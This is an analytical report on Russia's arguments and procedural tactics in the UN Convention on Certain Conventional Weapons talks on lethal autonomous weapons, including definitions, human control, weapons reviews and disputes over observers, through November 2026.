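# Russia's position on lethal autonomous weapons in the UN talks in Geneva

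## The Geneva talks and how they take decisions

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are usually described as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, but governments have never agreed a binding definition. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to consider whether LAWS need their own international law. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Most governments that have taken a position want new rules, but Russia does not. Because the CCW's members decide by consensus, one state can block a decision that all the others support.

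### A framework treaty with five protocols

The CCW is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed forces fight, regardless of who started the war. Under IHL, anyone planning an attack must distinguish civilians from military targets, refrain from attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions to spare civilians. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether a new weapon would be lawful, which is known as an Article 36 review. These duties apply to every weapon, and states use the CCW when they want to add rules for a specific one.

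According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the main text of the convention contains general provisions, such as how to join, and the bans and restrictions are in separate agreements called protocols.

| Protocol | Subject | Adopted | Parties, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | 1980 | 119 |
| II | Mines and booby traps | 1980, amended 1996 | 106 (amended version) |
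| III | Incendiary weapons | 1980 | 115 |
| IV | Blinding laser weapons | 1995 | 109 |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | 2003 | 97 |

The counts come from UNODA and date from when the CCW had 126 parties. It now has 128, including Russia, the United States, China and Ukraine.

Under Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980), a state that joins must accept at least two of the convention's protocols and may decline the rest. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority agrees, the Secretary-General convenes the conference and invites all states, including those outside the CCW. Parties can also consider a proposal at a review conference, which they hold about every five years. An adopted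 protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents to it.

A protocol on LAWS would therefore bind Russia only if it chose to accept it. However, an objector can stop other states from adopting a protocol for themselves within the CCW. Treaty supporters have had a reason to tolerate this, because a rule written without the big military powers might not cover the armies most likely to field the weapons.

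### Consensus, and forums that can vote

Consensus in disarmament talks means that no state formally objects. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) distinguishes this from unanimity. A delegation can dislike much of a text, record its reservations and still let the text pass. Asking for a vote counts as an objection.

There is a decent case for deciding by consensus, because disarmament affects national security and governments are more likely to keep a rule that they all at least tolerated. But Ebo and Prizeman, who both work for the UN's disarmament office, write that other states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus. A single state's objection in Geneva is therefore poor evidence that no other state shares it.

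The UN General Assembly can vote, and supporters of several treaties have used it to get around blocked negotiations. In 1996 they took the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty out of the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, and the Assembly adopted it with India voting against. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at its negotiating conference, supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. A conference whose rules allowed voting adopted the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1. The weakness of this method is that states with the weapons can stay out of the negotiations, as all the nuclear-armed states did in 2017.

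It is not clear that the CCW's rules strictly require consensus, though its diplomats habitually act as if they do. Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers decisions to Article 8 of the convention, which requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". Neither provision contains the word "consensus". Delegates adopted the convention without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote, according to Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021). The UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that this failure to agree set no rule for the future and that the parties could choose another procedure. Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, wants them to choose a two-thirds majority.

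Moving from consensus to voting would itself require a decision on procedure. According to a United Nations record, the preparatory committee for the 2001 review conference recommended a statement on Rule 34 affirming that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had never voted. Rosert cites Rule 18 to argue that a majority of parties would be a sufficient quorum for a decision on procedure. In the 2006 draft, however, Rule 18 sets only how many states must take part for a meeting to count, not how many must agree. A government that opposed a LAWS treaty would presumably also object to a new voting rule.

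### Has the CCW made no new law in 30 years?

Critics of consensus often point to the CCW's record. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites the Guardian for the claim that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years.

The parties to the convention have made new law on other subjects. In 2001 they amended the convention itself to cover civil wars as well as wars between states. In November 2003 they adopted Protocol V, on unexploded and abandoned munitions, which is legally binding and has been in force since 2006.

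Protocol V mainly deals with cleaning up after fighting and does not ban any weapon. Rosert calls it "fairly weak" because it makes the countries with munitions in their soil responsible for clearance, rather than whoever fired them. The parties last banned a new category of weapon in 1995, when they prohibited blinding lasers, and last tightened restrictions on a type of weapon in May 1996, when they amended the protocol on mines. UNODA cites the laser protocol as a case where states banned a weapon before anyone had used it, which makes it the obvious precedent for people who want early action on LAWS.

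The larger bans of the period were negotiated outside the UN. Governments that wanted to outlaw anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions could not get consensus in the CCW, so they worked with campaign groups to negotiate their own treaties through the Ottawa Process for mines (1997) and the Oslo Process for cluster munitions (2008). In January 2021 Rosert counted 164 parties to the mine ban and 110 to the cluster munitions ban, against 96 for Protocol V. These counts make the two bans look slightly stronger than they are, because they do not show which armies stayed out. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, also mentions recent European withdrawals from the mine ban over threats from Russia.

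### The talks from 2014 to 2026

The CCW parties began discussing LAWS at informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The mandate for these meetings did not indicate what they should produce, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a history by the Russian think tank PIR Center. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed LAWS formally since 2017.

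The group's name is misleading, because every CCW party can take part and the delegates speak for their governments. Observers such as the International Committee of the Red Cross may join the deliberations but cannot take part in decisions. Under the 2006 draft rules, campaign groups may attend public meetings, but they may speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves.

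The group's main early result was a list of eleven guiding principles, completed in 2019. The first is that IHL applies fully to LAWS. Under others, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and commanders must answer for these systems within a human chain of command. The list also covers legal reviews of new weapons, the danger that terrorists acquire them, the need not to hamper peaceful technology, and the need to avoid describing the machines as if they were human. The last principle is that the CCW offers an appropriate framework for the subject.

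The principles are not binding, but they still have some influence. Diplomats often treat text passed by consensus as what Ebo and Prizeman call "agreed language", which they can reuse without renegotiating it. Anyone who wants to keep the talks on LAWS in Geneva can cite the last principle against those who would rather move them elsewhere.

The principles did not settle whether to write new law. The Sixth Review Conference could have settled this in December 2021. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a few countries used consensus to block progress on both autonomous and incendiary weapons. The *CCW Report*, a bulletin from the conference by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, complained that delegations treated consensus as an "absolute veto". The GGE continued with a discussion mandate, which is an instruction to examine a subject. Treaty supporters had wanted a negotiating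 mandate, under which the group would have drafted an agreement for states to adopt.

In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE a more specific task, which ran until 2026. The group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument. "Elements" are building blocks, not a draft treaty, and an "instrument" can be any agreed text, binding or not. A government that opposed new law could therefore help write the elements without conceding that law would follow.

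Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired this phase and worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the discussions went on. Le Poidevin reports that the version of early 2026 covered systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and that it proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" to keep them within IHL. The group had only ten days of formal meetings in 2026. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that when the last session opened on 31 August, in den Bosch told delegations they had the room for 30 more hours. He described their mandate as "Nothing less, but also nothing more." The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and the Seventh Review Conference in November agreed to keep working on an instrument without committing to binding rules,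 as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### What the talks could produce

Throughout these years the talks could have led to a binding protocol to the CCW, a non-binding text such as a political declaration, or a treaty that willing states made elsewhere, or they could have continued. The consensus rule favours continued talks, because the law stays as it is when the parties cannot agree on a step forward. A government content with existing law can therefore prevent change within the CCW by continuing to object. Its opponents have to persuade every other party or leave the talks, and in den Bosch told Le Poidevin that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if there was no agreement.

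Campaigners have also promoted a route within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the main campaign coalition, recommends the Article 8 procedure if consensus fails. A majority of the 128 parties, 65, could convene a negotiating conference, and by the coalition's count 66 had already declared themselves ready to negotiate on the rolling text. But declaring support in the GGE is a much smaller step than sending the Secretary-General a formal reply that overrides Russia and the United States. The Article 8 majority also only convenes the conference. States there would still have to adopt the protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, which would restart the old argument about consensus.

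Most proposals for the content of new rules take a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. Le Poidevin describes the prohibited tier as systems that do not comply with existing international law. States would set conditions on the use of all other systems, such as limits on the kinds of target or on how long and over what area a system may operate.

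The hard part is deciding what to prohibit. A ban limited to weapons that nobody could use lawfully would mostly repeat existing law, though it might make that law clearer. Some proposals go much further. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems whose workings and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on anti-personnel systems and concedes that the rolling text does not contain one. Governments that endorse the two-tier approach may therefore have quite different treaties in mind.

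### The camps

The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument, based on their public statements. The CCW has a similar number of parties, but the count includes states outside it. A state may also favour a treaty in general without accepting a particular draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for treaty negotiations at the 2026 review conference.

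Other governments would start negotiating before deciding on the legal form. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states had called in September 2025 for negotiations on "an instrument" based on the rolling text. By August 2026 the coalition counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on that basis. Many of them also want a binding treaty, but the open wording lets them begin negotiations alongside governments that are still undecided.

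China's position is hard to classify. PIR Center groups it with Russia and India as states that opposed a binding instrument in the GGE. At other times China has supported a binding agreement, but with a definition of LAWS so narrow that much of the equipment it is developing would not be covered.

Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, told Edwards that only about a dozen states outright opposed a new treaty, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Russia argues that existing IHL already limits these weapons sufficiently.

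## Russia's case that no new law is needed

Russia's written case has hardened. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), a paper for the GGE, Russia mostly complained about "speculative discussions divorced from reality", because nobody had yet built real LAWS and governments could not agree on what the term meant. It still described the subject of the talks as the "possible restriction" of their use. By the time of *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia was calling existing law sufficient and opposing both a legally binding instrument and a moratorium.

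In 2024 Russia sent the UN Secretary-General a submission with its own definition of LAWS and a list of ways to keep them under human control. A year later it sent a paper on military AI in general, which repeated the list and rejected more of the vocabulary that other states use. The later paper did not define LAWS, but this may mean little because its subject was wider. In its newest full statement, from June 2026, Russia argues that even discussing restrictions is premature until states share a "basic language" (Russian Federation, 2026).

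Russia supports the 2019 guiding principles, and in September 2026 it joined the consensus on the GGE's report, which contains a working characterization of LAWS and calls for control and human judgement. The following week its delegate told a preparatory meeting that Russia's position on regulation "remains unchanged", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In 2021 and 2024 Russia called it premature to negotiate even rules of conduct. By contrast, the United States and five allies proposed non-binding principles and good practices in March 2022, as Anand and Puscas (2023) describe in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies*.

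### A definition that leaves out munitions

In its 2024 submission, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance here means munitions such as bombs, shells and missiles.

The 2018 paper contains a broader definition, which Russia's Defence Ministry was using at the time for autonomous weapons in general. It covers unmanned equipment that "is not a munition" and that works by remote control, autonomously or through a mixture of both, so it would include an ordinary remotely piloted drone. Russia did not propose this definition as the scope of the talks, and in the same paper it opposed discussing drones there at all.

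The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and it makes no exception for munitions. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS used a similar description.

Suppose a soldier launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. The soldier has set it to search a few square kilometres for armoured vehicles, but has no particular vehicle in mind. Twenty minutes later it finds one and hits it without anyone having approved the strike.

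Under the Red Cross definition this is an autonomous weapon, because the machine selected the vehicle. It also falls within the 2025 rolling text, which included systems even if a human sets the parameters of the target. The GGE's chair, In den Bosch, explained the final wording in September 2026, in a session that the United Nations transcribed. He said the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A system is still covered if personnel choose only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. He distinguished this from a case where personnel have themselves identified a particular formation.

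Russia's definition excludes the munition because the aircraft is itself the warhead, which makes it ordnance. A Russian lawyer could also argue that the soldier who launched it was an operator and was involved, although Russia does not explain what "involvement" means. The Defence Ministry's 2018 wording leads to the same result a little less clearly, because after excluding munitions in general, the ministry listed unguided munitions, munitions that a human controls, and mines as things its definitions do not apply to, but did not list munitions that guide themselves.

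The same camera and software could be put on a reusable drone that drops a grenade on the vehicle and flies home. Russia's main ground for exclusion would then no longer apply, because the drone is not ordnance. Yet the people in the vehicle would face the same risk of a machine's mistake, and the soldier would know just as little about what the drone will attack. It is hard to see why the legal rules should depend on whether the aircraft returns.

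Russia says it is concerned that a definition based on selecting and attacking targets would cover highly automated systems that armies already use. In 2018 it argued that such a definition reflects a wish to take these functions away from machines, even though machines sometimes perform them better than people. *Red Flags of Automating Violence* (Acheson 2024), a campaigner's account of the March 2024 session, reports that US delegates also defended systems already in use "without legal controversy".

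However, a state can define autonomous weapons broadly and still seek a narrow ban. In 2022 seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed a two-tier approach that would have outlawed only systems operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. Russia's narrower definition covers roughly the systems that these states would ban, and Russia does not want to ban even those.

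### Human control, in a form each state chooses

Russia has consistently written that people must keep control over LAWS, however advanced the systems become. It also insists that each state should decide the "forms and methods" of control for itself, and that direct control by an operator is only one of them.

Russia's 2024 submission lists the alternatives. A state can make the system more reliable, limit the types of target, or limit how long, where and on what scale the system operates. It can let people intervene and switch the system off, test it in real operating conditions, and allow only trained people to run it. The list also includes control over production and disposal, which is worthwhile but has little to do with a particular attack.

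In the same submission, Russia wants the control system to allow a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to change what the weapon is doing or deactivate it. It also recommends that operators monitor the weapon continuously and be able to end a mission in an emergency. An operator who watches a weapon throughout its mission and can stop it seems to be involved. Read literally, Russia's definition of LAWS would therefore exclude a weapon that followed Russia's own advice.

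Read more charitably, "without any involvement" may mean only that the machine can do the job without an operator's help, even if an operator is standing by to interrupt it. That would remove most of the contradiction. But then launching a loitering munition would not count as involvement either, and only the exception for ordnance would keep the munition out of the definition. The phrase "upper-level control system" is also unclear. If it can mean another machine, the deactivation requirement does not guarantee that a person can intervene.

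Much of Russia's list overlaps with what supporters of new rules want. The International Committee of the Red Cross set out its view of the GGE's draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* summarises an earlier text that the group agreed by consensus.

| Measure | Russia in 2024: a means each state may choose | Other texts and proposals |
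|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limit the types | ICRC: only objects that are military by nature, and never people |
| Time and area | Limit duration, geography and scale | GGE in 2023: states should limit duration and scope, per Digital Watch |
| Testing | Test in real operating conditions | ICRC: keep the draft's duty to test in realistic and variable conditions |
| Reliability | Increase reliability and fault tolerance | ICRC: keep the requirement that targeting functions be adequately predictable and reliable |
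| Training | Admit only people who have mastered the procedures | GGE in 2023: operators must have adequate training, per Digital Watch |

Russia wrote in 2021 that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make LAWS more predictable and so promote compliance with IHL. The dispute is therefore more about whether states should have to adopt such limits than about whether the limits help. A government could choose only good training and careful manufacturing from Russia's list, set no limit on area or duration, and still maintain that its weapons were under human control.

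Russia objects most strongly to the phrase "meaningful human control", which it considers political and unrelated to law. Russia is right that the phrase is vague, and in 2018 it doubted whether anyone could develop criteria for how "significant" control must be. But IHL already relies on standards that nobody can measure exactly, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The phrase's vagueness is a reason to spell out the standard, which was roughly the purpose of the rolling text.

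By 2025 Russia had extended the objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". This is hard to reconcile with its other statements. The same paper lists reliability first among Russia's own control measures, and in 2021 Russia used predictability as an argument for limits.

At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. Russia would presumably reply that armies differ in their technology and need flexibility. That may justify leaving engineering decisions to each state, but it is a weaker reason for having no common minimum standard.

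### Is existing law enough?

Russia's first premise is that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including lethal autonomous weapons. Almost nobody in Geneva disputes this, but it does not settle whether these weapons need specific rules. The law also applied to blinding lasers and mines, and states still wrote protocols on both.

The ICRC gives two examples of what specific rules might add. The first would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian bus is a military objective only while it is carrying troops, and they might get off before the weapon strikes. The second would ban autonomous weapons used to attack people. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are protected, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating that protection.

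Russia could answer that attacking the bus or the surrendering soldier is already illegal. That is true, but the disagreement is about whether to judge each attack separately or set a rule in advance. A rule set in advance is easier to follow and to check, but it would also forbid some attacks that would have been lawful. Diplomats were still arguing about this in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that one draft at that time called for a new text that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law.

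Russia's case also rests on national weapons reviews under Article 36. Russia notes, correctly, that the article does not prescribe how to conduct a review or require a state to publish the results. It sees this flexibility as useful and opposes a universal review procedure, but would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice. In 2021 it wrote that it had a nationwide system for complying with the article.

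Nobody outside Russia can check its weapon reviews. Acheson reports that in March 2024 Russian delegates also argued that a review does not automatically prohibit a weapon that is incompatible with IHL. Acheson infers that Russia believes it can build whatever it likes without explaining itself, which goes further than the reported remarks. Still, if a failed review does not stop a weapon and the results stay secret, reviews can give other countries little reassurance. The review requirement in Additional Protocol I also does not bind every state. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye reminded the GGE in September 2026 that it is not a party to the protocol, and said that it would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations. Russia wants to persuade more states to join the protocol, which would extend the requirement to them but would not open the results to outside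 scrutiny.

Russia's third premise is that a human is always responsible. In its view, the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use must answer for it, and developers and manufacturers are responsible for their own decisions. Critics reply that naming a responsible person is not enough. Den Bosch, in a summary of their view carried by the Indian news site ThePrint, writes that IHL puts obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, which leaves gaps in accountability that new rules might close. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the GGE in March, that accountability is only possible with meaningful human control, which depends partly on users understanding how a system functions.

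Suppose the loitering munition hits an ambulance because of a flaw that no commander could have foreseen. It seems unfair to hold the commander responsible, but leaving nobody responsible would defeat the purpose of the rule. Russia's requirement that the official have "adequate knowledge and skills" about the system is a sensible response. But a commander can hardly have adequate knowledge of a weapon that is neither predictable nor explainable, and Russia does not want the talks to discuss predictability or explainability.

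### Human error and the drone war in Ukraine

Russia also argues that autonomy can make war less dangerous for civilians. Machines do not get tired or frightened, and Russia wrote in 2024 that it is "common knowledge" that LAWS can outperform human operators and make fewer errors. It cites no studies or trials. In 2018 it gave the example of guided bombs, which hit their targets more accurately than unguided ones. But a person has usually chosen a guided bomb's target, so the example does not show that a machine would choose targets more accurately than a person.

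Russia lists the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the human weaknesses that machines would avoid. Such attitudes can lead people to commit atrocities, but they can also lead a soldier to hold fire when an order is wrong, which Russia does not consider in its papers.

In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, compares Russia's argument with its conduct in the war in Ukraine. He concludes that Russia's use of drones has undermined compliance with IHL. By his figures, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than in 2024. He adds that Russian drones frequently hit homes, civilian vehicles, hospitals and schools, and that investigators have described deliberate attacks on civilians.

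We cannot tell from these numbers whether an autonomous weapon would make more or fewer mistakes than a person. Most of the drones had human operators, and Mako writes that people still make the final decision to attack even where machine vision helps with navigation and recognising targets. He does not break the casualties down by degree of autonomy or compare them with the number of drones flown, so casualties could have more than doubled because both armies used many more drones. His conclusion that AI-enhanced systems are more likely to "corrode" compliance than strengthen it goes beyond this evidence.

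The war shows that human control of a weapon does not ensure its lawful use. Mako's best example is the drone that trails a fibre-optic cable. The cable resists jamming, so the operator can watch the target and call off the attack until the last moment. Russia recommends this kind of timely intervention, but by Mako's account Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians. A more accurate machine would not prevent such attacks, because they are deliberate.

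These cases are a problem for both sides, but a bigger one for Russia. Treaty supporters cannot assume that human control will protect civilians, since the operators had plenty of control. Russia argues that states can address concerns about LAWS by faithfully implementing existing law, and its 2025 submission said that its armed forces "adhere strictly" to IHL. If Mako's account is right, Russia is a poor example of the good faith its argument depends on.

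### Ethics, civilian technology and timing

Russia wrote in 2021, 2024 and 2025 that the principles of humanity, the dictates of public conscience and human rights cannot be the "sole sufficient" basis for banning a weapon. The first two phrases come from the Martens clause, a long-standing provision of IHL that protects people in cases that treaties do not cover. It is reasonable to say that these principles are not sufficient on their own, and few of Russia's opponents need to deny it. The ICRC bases its proposals on the risk of violating IHL as well as on ethics. It also raises the concern that police might acquire anti-personnel weapons built for war, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. IHL alone does not address this problem.

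In June 2026 Russia went further and called it "counterproductive" to bring ethics and human rights law into the dialogue on military AI at all, because states disagree about how human rights law interacts with IHL. But its earlier position, that these considerations are not enough by themselves, gives no reason to exclude them. According to Acheson, Switzerland's delegates explained in 2024 that these considerations matter because the talks were prompted by the prospect of machines making life-and-death "decisions" that only humans have made until now.

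Finally, Russia argues that early rules would hold back civilian robotics and AI, and could restrict developing countries' access to them. This worry has some basis, since the same software can steer a delivery drone and a weapon, and in 2021 Russia was also objecting to a moratorium on the underlying technologies. It applies less to the ICRC's proposals, which concern weapons and their targets. Russia itself recommended this focus in its June 2026 paper, arguing that AI is neutral and that states should discuss how armies apply it. The 1995 protocol took the same approach by banning lasers designed to blind people, and surgeons and manufacturers still use lasers.

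Russia's argument about timing is harder to answer because it sets no limit on how long restrictions must wait. If states must first agree on vocabulary, and agreement requires consensus, a state that dislikes restrictions can help keep the vocabulary unsettled. The working characterization of September 2026 gave the parties at least a provisional common language, though Türkiye stressed that it was without prejudice to later understandings.

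Russia did not treat this as enough. In October Oleg Postnikov, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, criticised "radically minded" states that want an immediate ban, the state broadcaster Vesti reported in *В МИД России прокомментировали возможность запрета боевых систем с ИИ* (2026). On 16 November his deputy, Konstantin Vorontsov, said Russia did not "at the moment" share the view that the time had come for restrictions beyond existing law, the state outlet RT reported in *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026). He wanted the GGE to have a new mandate and to concentrate on the questions that still divided its members.

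## Russia's objections to procedure and to other forums

On the day that Vorontsov asked for a new GGE mandate, Russian delegates in Geneva stopped the review conference from adopting its agenda. They were disputing when observer organisations may speak at CCW meetings and what they may say. This dispute has disrupted talks on mines as well as on LAWS. Russia separately objects, for different reasons, to states discussing LAWS outside the CCW.

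### Meetings without an agenda

A CCW meeting normally begins by adopting an agenda and confirming its rules of procedure, and any party can object to either. If the objection stands, the chair can suggest continuing in "informal mode". When this happened in November 2024, delegates kept all the usual conference services except the UN's webcast, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). Without the webcast, anyone outside the building has to rely on second-hand accounts.

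Informal talks are also easier to disown later. In July 2022 Russia argued that the GGE's annual report could not reflect that March's discussions because they had been informal. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 9* (2022) points out that they were informal because Russia had blocked the agenda.

The CCW's parties can still take decisions when the agenda is blocked, as long as nobody objects. The November 2024 meeting adopted a final report and fixed the GGE's dates for 2025. The annual conference on mines in November 2025 reached no consensus on an agenda or rules, yet the United Nations' *Final document* (2025) shows that it approved cost estimates, a provisional agenda for the next year and an appeal for more states to join the mines protocol. Routine business therefore continues, but open debate depends on the state that objected.

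### From travel to observers

Russia made its first procedural objection at the GGE in March 2022, shortly after it invaded Ukraine. It said that others were discriminating against its delegation, because sanctions had made it harder for its experts to travel from Moscow. Switzerland replied that it had no restrictions keeping Russian officials out. Germany accepted that the journey had become less convenient, but said that Russia had chosen not to send anyone from Moscow. The United Kingdom said that pandemic travel rules had kept it away from the review conference three months earlier, but that it had not held up the meeting. *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022) reports that the argument took up two of the session's five days. Russia then let the discussion begin only informally, with the webcast off.

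Russia slowed the GGE that spring but did not stop it. Delegates spent the other three days on substance, including a proposal by ten delegations for a route to a new protocol. Acheson (2022) notes in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* that the chair added three informal online meetings in April and June.

By July 2022 Russia was arguing against the participation of campaign groups in the GGE, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 10*. In November 2023 it objected to observers at the annual meeting of all CCW parties, which took place entirely in informal mode for the first time. The same happened in November 2024, after delegates spent most of the first day on the rules.

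Russia's legal argument is that Chapter 10 of the rules of procedure, which covers observers, gives them no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions. Its delegate said this at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations automatic transcript. He also complained of "accusatory, politicized statements" in 2022 and 2023, and said that EU countries in particular had rejected a compromise from the chair of the mines conference.

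Russia has a point about campaign groups, at least under the 2006 draft rules, which let them speak only with permission. But Austria argued in 2024 that the chapter clearly intends observers to take an active part, and that the Red Cross and campaign groups had been instrumental in creating the convention. Germany doubted that a meeting that only had to confirm the rules could reinterpret them so drastically. Austria also noted that a party can already raise a point of order if a speaker strays. This seems the most practical answer, since it deals with the offending speech without restricting other observers.

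Russia's terms have changed from meeting to meeting. Varella quotes the 2024 terms, and the transcript contains the September 2026 terms. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) is the source for the November 2026 terms.

| | November 2024 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When observers may speak | Once each, after states have finished every substantive item | On each agenda item, after the states | In a single segment at the end of the day |
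| What they may say | Nothing "politicised" | Only matters in which they specialise, with no accusations against states | Nothing "politicised" |
| If an observer breaks the terms | No penalty specified | The confirmation of the rules becomes void | Any party can have the whole segment stopped |

The September terms were the mildest on timing. The chair told Russia that letting states speak first was long-established practice, and the meeting confirmed its rules without objection. Russia stressed that it was making an exception for a technical meeting and setting no precedent.

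### November 2026

The annual conference on explosive remnants of war met on 12 November, and the one on mines and booby traps met the next day. Russia would accept their agendas, rules and timetables only if they restricted the observers. Both conferences ended without adopting an agenda.

Løvold reports that Russia's target was the EU, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. On the Friday, a Russian representative accused the EU of continuing to "abuse its status as an observer". Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, replied that these terms would create "a prospective veto" on observers' statements. Germany, with other EU members, warned that a single delegation could then end the segment, a power that belongs to the conference president. The United Kingdom said that putting observers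 last "implies that they have nothing to add". Objections also came from outside Europe, from the United States and Panama.

Diplomats looked for a compromise over the weekend but had not found one by Sunday evening. On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda at the review conference's opening session, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

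The conference continued despite the dispute. Pakistan was already pressing for a decision on LAWS on Tuesday, and early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol, according to Løvold. By Friday delegates were bargaining over the wording in a closed meeting. The dispute seems to have taken about a day from the LAWS debate and made it less open.

The two annual conferences, which check what countries are doing to reduce the harm from mines, booby traps and abandoned munitions, were disrupted more. In 2026 neither adopted an agenda. The dispute over observers also left the review conference less time to examine the existing protocols.

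### Delay, or a quarrel about Ukraine?

Russia had an obvious motive for delay. On the morning the conference opened, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. Time spent debating observers left less time to discuss a mandate. Acheson argues that Russia, the United States and Israel all benefit from a stalemate because they are developing these weapons. It also looks suspicious that Russia's grounds for objecting changed from travel to observers while the effect on the meetings stayed much the same.

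However, Russia did not need a procedural fight to prevent a treaty. It could refuse a negotiating mandate even with an agenda in place, and it did so a few days later. In September 2026 it had also let the GGE adopt its report and the preparatory meeting confirm its rules, although it could have blocked either.

The meetings on other weapons also suggest a quarrel with the EU rather than a plan to hold up LAWS rules, because LAWS were not on their agendas. In 2024, France, Italy, Ukraine and the United States had already regretted that the conferences on mines and explosive remnants could not discuss substance. Russia even gave up a discussion it wanted. Its working paper of November 2024 supported further talks on improvised explosive devices under the mines protocol (Russian Federation, 2024), and that subject was on the provisional agenda of the conference that collapsed on 13 November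 2026. The travel complaint of 2022 is also consistent with a quarrel with the EU, since it arose from sanctions over the same war.

The problem with this explanation is that Russia stood to gain little. All 27 EU members are parties to the CCW and can condemn the war in their own names. In November 2024 a group of 46 states expressed deep concern about reports that Russia was violating the convention in Ukraine, and restrictions on observers would not have stopped any of them from speaking. Perhaps Russia objects to the EU's standing as a separate speaker, or wants its critics to face consequences. Meeting in informal mode also keeps criticism of Russia's use of mines off the webcast.

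On balance, the quarrel over Ukraine explains Russia's choice of meetings better than a plan to delay LAWS rules does, though Russia may have had both motives. A government that wanted LAWS rules would have hesitated to spend the conference's first day disputing the EU's speaking slot. Russia did not want such rules, so it did not have that reason to hold back.

### Consensus on procedure

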